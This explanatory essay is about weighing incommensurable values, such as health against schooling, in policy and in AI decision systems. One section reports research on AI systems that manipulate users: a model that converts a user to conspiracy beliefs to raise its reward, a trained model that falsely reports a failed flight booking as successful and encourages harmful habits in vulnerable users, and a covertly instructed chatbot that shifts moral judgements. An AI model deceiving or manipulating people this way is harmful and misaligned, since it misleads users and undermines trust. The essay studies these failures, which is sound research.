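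A single ratio is unreliable when an item might be worthless or harmful, because two harmful projects can have the same ratio as two beneficial ones. For such cases, QURI suggests storing a joint distribution, which in practice could be many simulated sets of values, each covering all the items. People who disagree about whether health or education matters more could still share estimates of how one clinic compares with another. QURI also suggests that language models might write these functions for very large numbers of items. A joint distribution would be especially useful there, because it would prevent the contradictions that arise when a model answers related questions in separate conversations.

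Storing the ratios does not solve the two-envelopes problem. With r at 0.2 or 0.6, the ratio of E to H is 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1, but the ratio of H to E is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. QURI's proposal does allow a function to take the judge as an input, so it could return a programme's value according to a Republican or a Democratic voter. The ministry could use this to show the comparison at each permissible rate without averaging the rates.

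### Sets of probabilities

Some beliefs are too vague for a single number. An official might think that the school programme will probably add about 2,000 school-years but have no reason to prefer a prior centred on 2,000 to one centred on 1,800 or 2,300. Imprecise probability represents such a belief with a set of probability distributions. When new evidence arrives, we apply Bayes' rule to every member of the set.

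Suppose the ministry's set of priors contains every bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 and a mean between 1,500 and 2,500. Before the trial, the chance that the yield is below 1,667 is 63 per cent on the most pessimistic prior and 5 per cent on the most optimistic. The trial raises the means to between 2,250 and 2,750, and lowers these two chances to 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

This method shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from an arbitrary choice of prior. But it may not give the ministry a single expected value to maximise. Isaac Levi's test also works here. An option passes if it has the highest expected value on at least one prior in the set, and several options may pass. The set must also exclude some priors from the start. If it included bell curves centred on every possible number, their means would still cover every possible number after the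 trial, however large it was.

Evidence narrows a set of priors but not the set of permissible exchange rates. Before the trial, the rate at which the schools matched the clinics lay between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the prior, so officials who agreed on a rate of 0.5 or 0.6 could still disagree about which programme was better. After the trial, the matching rate lies between 0.36 and 0.44. Under every prior, the clinics are now better at rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and the schools are better at 0.5 and 0.6, so any remaining disagreement is about the exchange rate, r.

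## When people's valuations change

Suppose an official sets r at 0.3, then raises it to 0.5 after a year running schools. The official's beliefs may have changed because they learned that schooling does more than they had thought, for example because pupils read medicine labels to their grandparents. Bayes' rule determines how large that change should be. Or the official's valuation may have changed, so that they care more about learning despite having learned nothing new about the effects of schooling.

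Bayes' rule does not apply to the second kind of change. The rule requires a claim that is true or false, and a probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. "A school-year is worth 0.5 life-years" is true or false only if r has a true value, as epistemicists believe. Even an epistemicist would find it hard to say how much more likely the official's experiences would be if r were 0.5 than if it were 0.3.

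Changes of valuation can also be predictable in a way that rational changes of belief cannot. In the earlier example of a pilot, an official who was 50 per cent confident in the school programme became 73 per cent confident when the pilot succeeded. If it had failed, the official's confidence would have fallen to 22 per cent. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, 55 and 45 per cent, these figures average 50, the official's original confidence. The average matches the original confidence in every Bayesian update, so anyone who expects the evidence to raise their confidence on average should be more confident already. No such rule applies to valuations, so the official might know beforehand that a year in schools makes people care more about schooling and still have no reason to adopt the higher rate now.

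### Patients and the public

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that kidney patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people thought it would be 0.39. Either healthy people misjudge life on dialysis, or patients exaggerate how well they feel.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested these explanations in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* with 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants carried handheld computers that prompted them at random times through the day, usually once in every 90 minutes, to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients also estimated their own moods accurately, which counts against exaggeration. Healthy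 people who imagined being on dialysis did not foresee how well patients adapt. Patients made a similar mistake, according to *The Psychologist*, in thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in mood, and only about a third of the patients approached took part. Still, the study suggests that some of the gap in ratings comes from a factual error by healthy people, which better information could correct. Patients may still be worse off on dialysis, since someone can be as cheerful as their neighbours and still want to be rid of three long sessions a week attached to a machine.

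The ministry's decision could depend on whose rating it uses. If H's 1,000 life-years come entirely from curing people on dialysis, and the ministry calculated them with the public's rating, switching to the patients' rating cuts H to 721 life-years, because each cured year gains 0.44 instead of 0.61. The schools would then be better at three of the four permissible rates. If the clinics instead keep dialysis patients alive without curing them, the same switch raises H to 1,436 life-years, because each extra year counts as 0.56 instead of 0.39. The schools would then be better only at a rate of 0.6. Patients' ratings therefore make it look more valuable to keep ill people alive and less valuable to cure them.

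Patients in most countries rate their own health higher than the public rates the same condition, a pattern that Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014) call nearly universal in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*. Adaptation cannot fully explain this gap. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, 483 people with low back pain rated their own health at 0.731 on average, compared with 0.632 using the public's weights. If people gradually got used to the pain, the gap should be widest among those who had been in pain longest, but it was 0.092 for chronic pain and 0.115 for recent pain.

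Some of the gap between patients' and the public's values may come from how the values are measured. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values when both rated hypothetical conditions, but patients gave higher values when they rated their own health. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the difference comes from measurement methods. The gap may also be reversed for mental illness, since *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give them more weight than the public does.

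Health economists usually use the public's valuations of health rather than patients'. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* lists the usual reasons: the public pays the taxes, patients adapt to illness, and patients might skew their answers to attract funding. But healthy people may know too little about severe illness to judge it. In *A Patient's Perspective of Measuring Health Outcomes*, a writer who spent about a year bedbound, sleeping 22 hours a day, recalls healthy people saying they would rather be dead. The writer never wished to die, and would choose another such year over repeating a year of high school.

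However, living with a condition doesn't qualify everyone to compare it with life without it. As *Disability Weights* points out, a person blind from birth has never had sight. Taxpayers may be entitled to decide how much to spend on dialysis patients, but that doesn't make them better judges of what dialysis is like, which weakens the taxpayer argument.

### When the scale moves

In 1979, the psychologist George Howard and colleagues studied a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, yet they said in interviews that it had helped. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard's explanation was that the course had changed people's idea of what counts as dogmatic. He called this a response shift. To detect it, he added a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again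 by their present standards.

Researchers now distinguish three kinds of response shift. In recalibration, people change what a point on the scale means, as when someone who has had chemotherapy stops calling ordinary tiredness "severe". In reconceptualisation, they change what they think the question is about. In reprioritisation, they change how much each part of life matters to them, and this is the only one of the three that is plainly a change in exchange rates.

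*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected at least one response shift. However, the studies ran 4,868 tests in total, and only 16 per cent of these were positive. Recalibration effects were typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, while the effects of the other two kinds of response shift, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation, were rarely above 0.15.

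Effects of this size can matter when the benefit is also small. Suppose pupils rate their lives at 5 out of 10 both before and after a school programme, but afterwards rate their earlier lives at 4.5 on a then-test. The programme produced either no WELLBYs, based on the original rating, or half a WELLBY per pupil per year, based on the then-test. We can't tell which is right from the then-test, because pupils may misremember their earlier lives or assume that school must have done them good.

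People's answers also vary when their circumstances have barely changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in things like expected years of life gained, number of dependants and past crimes. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

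When a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, the choice may be hard enough that both answers were reasonable all along, but tiredness could produce the same data. If the average rate at which citizens trade one good for another moves from 0.4 to 0.45, a ministry should check how much individual answers vary from week to week before reporting that the public's valuations have changed.

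### Adapting to deprivation

Adaptation looks less benign when poverty causes it. Amartya Sen discussed a survey conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. If the ministry had allocated clinics by these answers, it would have favoured the widowers.

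Sen argued that people with little hope of improvement learn to want what they can get, and that a measure based on their satisfaction or desires understates their deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged the women to discuss their conditions, they did not consider those conditions unhealthy.

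Nussbaum's answer was a list of central capabilities that every government should secure up to a threshold, including bodily health and the ability to use one's mind with the help of an adequate education. An advantage of the list is that people keep their claim to clean water even if they get used to dirty water. Critics call it paternalistic because it allows outsiders to overrule what poor people say they want. It also doesn't give the ministry an exchange rate, because Nussbaum held that more of one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. On her view, a government that can afford only clinics or only schools wrongs someone whichever it chooses.

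A dialysis patient and a Singur widow may both report a better life than an outsider would expect, but there are reasons to treat their reports differently. The patient knows what health is like and has found other things to enjoy, while the widow may never have had enough food or care to know what she was missing. Jon Elster compared cases like the widow's to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One test is whether people keep their valuation once they know about the better option and can have it. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed theirs and began to demand better conditions.

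Schooling changes how people judge their health. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen noted that Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy of any large Indian state, and also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where people had far less schooling and shorter lives, had one of the lowest rates of self-reported illness. Educated people with access to doctors seem more likely to recognise illness and less likely to accept it, so a ministry that relied on self-reports could wrongly conclude that schooling harms health.

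### Schooling judged before and after

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we cannot assign a value to some experiences before we have them. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and you cannot understand it until you try. You cannot assign it a value because you don't know what it would be like. You also know it would change what you want. Your friends' enthusiasm is weak evidence, because becoming a vampire might make anyone enthusiastic about being one. Paul thinks having a child is a real choice of this kind.

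Richard Pettigrew has argued in reply that you can treat your future values like any other unknown. If you think there is a 70 per cent chance that you would love parenthood and a 30 per cent chance that you would hate it, you can calculate an expected value without knowing what either is like. Paul objects that relying on statistics about other parents means giving up deciding from your own point of view. That objection has less force against a ministry, which decides for thousands of people and has to use averages anyway. But statistics about how people will feel don't remove the problem that their values will have changed.

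School fits Paul's description in some ways. A child who cannot read does not know what it is like to enjoy a novel, and will probably value learning differently after ten years of school. Suppose the ministry bases r on the valuations of the people who would attend the schools. They value a school-year at 0.3 life-years without schooling and at 0.5 with it. The clinics are the better choice if r is 0.3, but the schools are better if it is 0.5.

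People will therefore approve of whichever programme the ministry funds. If it funds the schools, the people educated there will think schools were the better choice. If it funds the clinics, the same people will go without schooling, keep their rate of 0.3 and approve of the clinics. The result in Kerala suggests that schooling could also have the opposite effect and make people care more about health. If schooling lowered their rate from 0.5 to 0.3, they would think the ministry had chosen wrongly either way, because they would prefer the clinics if educated and the schools if not.

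In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves in such cases like the members of a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. If the ministry gives the schooled selves weight w and the unschooled selves the rest, the average rate is 0.3 + 0.2w, and the schools are better when w is more than one half. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w, and Pettigrew does not think one set of weights is correct for everyone.

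The two-envelopes problem also arises when one person's valuations change. With equal weights, H and E tie when measured in life-years, but H is ahead when measured in school-years, by 2,667 to 2,500.

The schooled selves know what both conditions are like, which is a good reason to give their valuations more weight, but not enough to settle the matter. People who have been through a cult's training also know what life was like before it, and they too endorse the result. Schooling has a better claim because it usually leaves people better able to question what they have learned, including the value of school. Agnes Callard adds in *Aspiration* (2018) that learners are often already trying to acquire a value they only partly grasp, like a student who takes a music class in order to come to love music. Where that is true, the ministry would be helping pupils become who they want to be, and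 the conflict between their earlier and later selves is smaller than it appears from the two rates.

### Systems that change what they measure

Schools openly change their pupils' values, and most parents want them to. A computer system that learns people's preferences and acts on them may also change those preferences, without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a formal model of this problem.

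In a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions, an AI system observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward that depends on what happened. It tries to maximise the total reward, and the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. An event that is good under the person's reward function today may therefore be bad under tomorrow's.

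In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by both reward functions, because the original Bob would never want this and the converted Bob always would. The model does not specify which Bob is right.

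In a second example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into years of misery.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each action | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | It pays to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
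| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or push the poet into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still fails the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often the system can do almost nothing |
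| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | The system is less capable and still chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone must pick the set, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and no other policy that passes this test dominates it. It treats possible future preferences much as the ministry treats its permissible rates. H and E are both better than doing nothing at either rate, 0.3 or 0.5, and neither is better than the other at both rates. ParetoUD would therefore rule out doing nothing but leave the ministry with the hard choice between H and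 E. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

The ministry's case illustrates the danger of the final-reward objective. Judged by the values each programme leaves people with, H scores 1,000 life-years and E scores 1,250. But a curriculum that persuaded pupils to value a school-year at 0.6 would score 1,500 without teaching them anything else. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

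Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably fix the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible preference change. A system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always cause that change if it raises the long-run average reward.

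No objective of this kind could separate good influence from bad using only the numbers. If Bob were a child who hated his first week of school and loved it ever after, the numbers could be the same, and most of us would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers must either judge which influence is legitimate or build systems so cautious that they rarely help.

### Evidence since 2024

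*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training produces such behaviour. The researchers trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In one experiment with conversations resembling therapy, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training and filters helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were themselves language models, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

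Experiments show that chatbots can change people's moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They secretly instructed a chatbot to push high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 26 people whose ratings it tried to move in both directions, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes remained two weeks later, and participants found the chatbot no more persuasive than a neutral one. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which would produce the same pattern, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out.

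A chatbot can shift people's values without being told to persuade them. For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Others read a fixed text written by AI. On a standard questionnaire, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals such as achievement, relative to tradition, security and concern for others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and had almost vanished by the next task.

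Longer use can change what people want from the technology. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 28-day trial with 981 people, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25 to 32 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82 to 77 per cent. Neither share changed much among people told to avoid personal topics. A system maximising real-time reward would exploit this pattern, although people may also have learned, correctly, that the chatbot was more helpful than they expected. The trial cannot separate that change of belief from a change in how much they value human company.

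Proposals for handling such influence remain general. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how AI changes people's preferences rather than treat those preferences as a fixed target. They want people's values to stay coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and people to endorse them on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that an assistant closely fitted to a user's past preferences will serve that user worse and worse as the user and their society change. Requiring endorsement on reflection is reasonable, but a system that can change people's values may also be able to change what they endorse.

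The ministry would face this problem if it used a chatbot to ask citizens for r. Asking them again two weeks later without the chatbot should remove a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found. But a shift like the one in Teng and colleagues' experiment would last beyond the two weeks and look like a settled opinion. To detect it, the ministry would have to ask a random half of the citizens the same question on paper instead and compare the two groups.

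## How AI systems combine conflicting objectives

If the ministry lets an AI system choose between programmes, the system needs a way to handle conflicts between objectives. Wang describes two basic methods. Scalarisation combines each option's results on the objectives into one number and picks the option with the highest. Pareto optimisation returns the Pareto frontier, which is every option that no other option dominates.

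Suppose the system has five options: doing nothing, H, H+, E, and the split programme, which adds 450 life-years and 1,125 school-years. To scalarise, it multiplies each programme's life-years by one weight and its school-years by another, then adds the results. If life-years have a weight of 1, the weight on school-years is the exchange rate r. When r is 0.5, the totals are 0, 1,000, 1,010, 1,250 and 1,012.5, so the system picks E. When r is 0.3, it picks H+.

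Weights that look neutral also set an exchange rate. If an engineer gives life-years and school-years a weight of 0.5 each, a school-year counts for as much as a life-year and r is 1. Engineers often rescale the objectives first, so that the best available result on each one scores 1. Equal weights then set r at 1,010/2,500, or 0.404, and H+ ties with E. If E added only 25 school-years instead of 2,500, rescaling would raise r to 40.4, and H+ and E would still tie.

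Pareto optimisation compares the programmes in pairs and drops H and the option of doing nothing, which leaves H+, E and the split programme on the frontier. A weighted sum would never choose the split programme, because at every rate either H+ or E scores higher. An engineer who wanted such compromises could score each programme by the larger of its two shortfalls from the best available results. H+ and E each fall 100 per cent short on one objective, while the split programme falls about 55 per cent short on both, so it would win. This rule is also a form of scalarisation, and it too relies on a judgement about how to compare shortfalls in health and schooling.

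### What a single reward function assumes

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can understand any goal as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what the hypothesis assumes.

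Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. (Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.) The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

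The first four axioms give each whole history a utility, u. We could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u, but this might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom makes it possible to calculate the reward, R, from the latest step alone:

u(step followed by history) = R(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

A ministry that wants to alternate between clinics and schools violates the fifth axiom. Its preference reverses each year, depending on which it chose the year before, but multiplying a difference by γ cannot reverse it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks. The ministry can fix this by including last year's programme in the information the reward function uses.

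Adding information does not fix a failure of completeness. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference between them, and only the first satisfies completeness. Officials who face a hard choice between H and E have no preference between them in this sense, so no reward function represents their goal. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, but the theorem about rewards requires it.

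One response is to give the system several rewards without combining them. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's result that several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, and a proof by Pitis and others that some problems with several objectives do not reduce to a single objective. Bowling and colleagues add that such goals always violate at least one of the axioms.

Maximising one goal subject to a constraint on another can violate independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. Suppose the ministry maximises expected life-years, provided that expected school-years are at least 1,000. E meets this condition and H does not, so the ministry prefers E. Now replace each programme with a coin toss between that programme and E. The toss that replaces E always gives E, which adds no life-years.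 The toss that replaces H gives either H or E, and averages 500 life-years and 1,250 school-years. It meets the condition and adds more life-years than E, so the ministry's preference reverses. This example does little to discredit independence, because the ministry's rule is strange in allowing a coin toss with an even chance of giving children no extra schooling.

### A car and a cyclist

Self-driving cars usually rely on scalarisation. Wang describes how, at each moment, the planning software generates several possible paths and gives each one a penalty score. The score is a weighted sum of penalties relating to safety, comfort, progress, energy use and keeping to the centre of the lane. The car follows the path with the lowest score.

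Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and has two possible paths, with these scores for three of the terms:

| Path | Risk | Discomfort | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Overtake | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If discomfort and delay each have a weight of 1 and risk has a weight of s, the total penalty is s + 9 for waiting and 3s + 3 for overtaking. The car overtakes if s is below 3.

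Engineers set such weights by trying them out in test scenarios. If the car keeps driving too slowly behind cyclists, they might lower s from 3.2 to 2.8. The car then drives more as its passengers expect, but puts cyclists at more risk to save the passengers time. Engineers can tell from the tests whether the car drives acceptably without asking whether the trade is fair to cyclists. Wang notes that nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement, although some writers think the real ethical question about self-driving cars is how they distribute risk in ordinary traffic. Much of the engineering research looks for ranges of weights that work reliably across driving conditions. Two weights in such a range could both make the car reliable but lead it to treat this cyclist differently.

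### Livers and lungs

When a donor's liver becomes available in the United States, someone has to decide how far it may travel. Sending it to the sickest patient in the country makes access less dependent on where people live, but a longer journey can damage the organ and costs more. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven families of rules for making this decision. One family ranks most patients by a single score:

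score = MELD − λ × distance to the donor hospital

MELD is a measure of how urgently a patient needs a liver, and λ is the exchange rate between urgency and distance, in MELD points per mile. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 35 and is 800 miles away, while another has a score of 30 and is 50 miles away. The sicker patient comes first if λ is less than 5/750, so that a MELD point counts for more than 150 miles. If λ is 0, distance doesn't matter and the liver goes to the sickest patient anywhere in the country.

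The researchers produced hundreds of policies by varying λ and the settings of the other six families. They simulated each policy 20 times using patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011, and recorded deaths, transport distance, the share of organs transported by air, and geographic fairness. They measured fairness by how much the typical MELD score at transplant varied between areas, since large variation means patients in some areas must become much sicker before they get a liver. They plotted the results as trade-off curves, along which reducing deaths further means accepting a worse result on another measure, such as fairness. They left policymakers to choose a point on the curve.

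The largest gain they report came from replacing MELD with a more accurate machine-learning estimate of each patient's risk, which reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year in simulations of the 11-district policy then in force. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that a continuous score using this estimate had the lowest overall mortality of the schemes compared, but doubt whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box".

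A later weighted score for allocating livers also improved two measures at once, so showing the improvement required no exchange rate between them. In simulations covering three years, *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* found that the score reduced deaths from 7,771 to 7,679 and average travel from 273 to 264 nautical miles, compared with a policy based on circles around the donor hospital. Designers face hard trade-offs only when they can no longer improve one measure without worsening another.

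At that point policymakers need to know how many more deaths would come with each gain in fairness, but the simulations are least reliable at predicting amounts. Kasiske and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions for an earlier policy, which gave the sickest patients wider access to livers, with what happened after it took effect in 2013. For patients with scores of 30 to 34, the simulator predicted that transplants would fall from 397 to 393 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, but they fell from 464 to 313. They conclude that the simulator reliably predicts only the direction of a change. In the most urgent category, however, it predicted that the death rate would rise, and the rate fell.

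The United States has since adopted a weighted sum for allocating donated lungs. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe a score that combines medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, the effort of transporting the organ, and how hard it is to find the patient a match. Children and past organ donors get extra points. People in the transplant system broadly agreed on what to include but argued about the weights. The researchers trained a fast approximation of the simulator so that a committee could name the outcomes it wanted and see which weights would come closest.

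The policy took effect in March 2023. The researchers' simulations suggested that it would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, and independent simulations suggested 87. The committee saw the likely consequences of different weights before choosing, which is a better way to choose than asking how important survival is compared with distance. But once the committee had chosen the weights, the formula ranked every pair of patients, including pairs on which committee members would have disagreed.

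### The Identification Problem

Wang argues that neither scalarisation nor Pareto optimisation can identify hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. A weighted sum always ranks one option first or gives a tie. A tie is not a hard choice, because the slightest improvement to one option breaks it.

A Pareto frontier shows only that no option on it dominates another. If H and E are the only options, both are on the frontier, whether officials find the choice hard or are exactly indifferent. H and a programme that adds three school-years would also both be on the frontier, even though everyone would choose H. In Wang's lopsided example, the options are preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and both are on the frontier because preventing the Holocaust doesn't provide any cake.

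An engineer might instead look for signs of indecision in the system's behaviour. Many systems give each possible action a probability, and the policy entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For two actions, it is 1 bit if the probabilities are both 50 per cent, about 0.47 bits if they are 90 and 10 per cent, and 0 if the system always does the same thing. High entropy could mean that a choice is hard, but Wang points out that it could also mean that the options are equally good or that the system lacks information.

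The small improvement argument doesn't help here. Suppose a system sets r at 0.4, so that it values H and E equally, and is designed to choose better options only somewhat more often. It might choose each half the time, then choose H+ over E 52.5 per cent of the time. Entropy would hardly change, and the same would be true if the choice were hard. Conversely, a system that sets r at 0.5 and always chooses the higher total has zero entropy when it chooses between H and E, however hard officials find the choice.

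### Why it matters for pluralist values

Wang's main reason for concern is what the paper calls the blockage problem. Suppose every expert in ethics agrees on which values matter and is certain about them, and they also agree that several ways of weighting those values are permissible and none is uniquely correct. Even with no disagreement or uncertainty left to resolve, a system with one set of weights fails to represent what the experts believe, because it ranks H against E and they do not. A few moral theories avoid the problem, including pure utilitarianism, which has only one value, and theories like John Rawls's that put principles in a strict order of priority. Most other views that recognise several values face it.

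Wang also argues that we would find such a system untrustworthy. If Sartre's student had chosen without difficulty between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him. The argument is less convincing for machines, since people have long trusted software that shows no difficulty in deciding. Wang acknowledges this, but thinks the problem is more serious for AI agents because they have more general tasks and less supervision.

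Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly that no fixed set of weights could ever represent human values. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality share no common measure. On this view, better data could not reveal the correct weights because there are none. A Pareto frontier only postpones the problem, because when the system has to act, it must still apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. Spizzirri objects that asking a human every time is impractical.

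This argument is too quick, because options that share no common measure can sometimes still be ranked. H, for example, is clearly better than three school-years. Arbitrary choice can also be consistent with human values, although Spizzirri thinks it abandons any claim to be aligned with them. If the ministry's values permit either H or E, a system that picks one at random does not violate those values.

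Spizzirri's better argument is that AI systems, once in wide use, can change what the words in their instructions mean. A designer might ask for transparency, meaning clear explanations, and systems might later become able to produce clear explanations that misrepresent how they reached an answer. Similarly, if AI tutors changed what pupils do all day, a count of school-years might no longer measure what the ministry cared about when it set r. This is a reason to revise the weights regularly, whether there is a single weight or a set of permissible ones.

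Researchers are working on systems that keep their objectives separate for longer. Wang cites several recent methods that learn a Pareto frontier of policies, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns one policy for one set of weights. These methods give people more policies to choose from, but they do not identify which choices are hard.

### An ensemble that must agree

Wang's proposed solution adapts Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible rankings. The system would contain several reward models, each with its own permissible set of weights. If all the models rank one option first, the system prefers it. If they all rank two options equally, the system is indifferent between them. If the models disagree, the choice is hard.

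Machine learning engineers often use several models together, as an ensemble, but they normally average the outputs or take a vote. Averaging the ministry's four permissible rates gives 0.4, which would make H and E equal. Requiring unanimity preserves the disagreement among the rates. The table compares the three methods, using a rate of 0.5 for the weighted sum.

| Choice | Weighted sum | Pareto frontier | Unanimous ensemble |
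|---|---|---|---|
| H or H+ | H+ | H+ | H+ |
| H or three school-years | H | Both | H |
| H or an identical programme | Tie | Both | Equal |
| H or E | E | Both | Hard choice |
| H+ or E | E | Both | Hard choice |

Of the three, only the ensemble treats all five choices as the officials do. It gives the same answer whether E is compared with H or with H+, so it also passes the small improvement test. Wang presents it as a concept and has not built it.

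The ensemble can also drop the split programme, as Levi's test does, if each member outputs only its top-ranked programme. If the members compare programmes in pairs, the split programme stays on the list.

### Robust optimisation

The ensemble resembles robust optimisation, an established method for making decisions when some numbers are uncertain. A common version chooses the option with the best worst case, but here its choice depends on the unit, as the averages do in the two-envelopes problem. In life-years, H is always worth 1,000 and E could be worth as little as 500, so the method chooses H. In school-years, E is always worth 2,500 and H could be worth as little as 1,667, so the method chooses E.

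Wang identifies two differences between the approaches. Robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists but is unknown, while the ensemble assumes that no set is correct. Robust optimisation also lets weights vary continuously over a range, while the ensemble uses a list of exact weights.

The second difference matters little for weighted sums. As a weight changes, the gap between two options' totals changes at a constant rate, so if the options rank the same way at both ends of a range, they rank the same way at every weight in between. The ministry would get the same verdicts from 0.2 and 0.6 alone as from all four rates. For a car with five cost terms, designers could fix one weight as the unit and set each of the other four high or low, which gives 16 combinations to check. Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model, but this is a serious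 obstacle only if each reward model is a large trained system.

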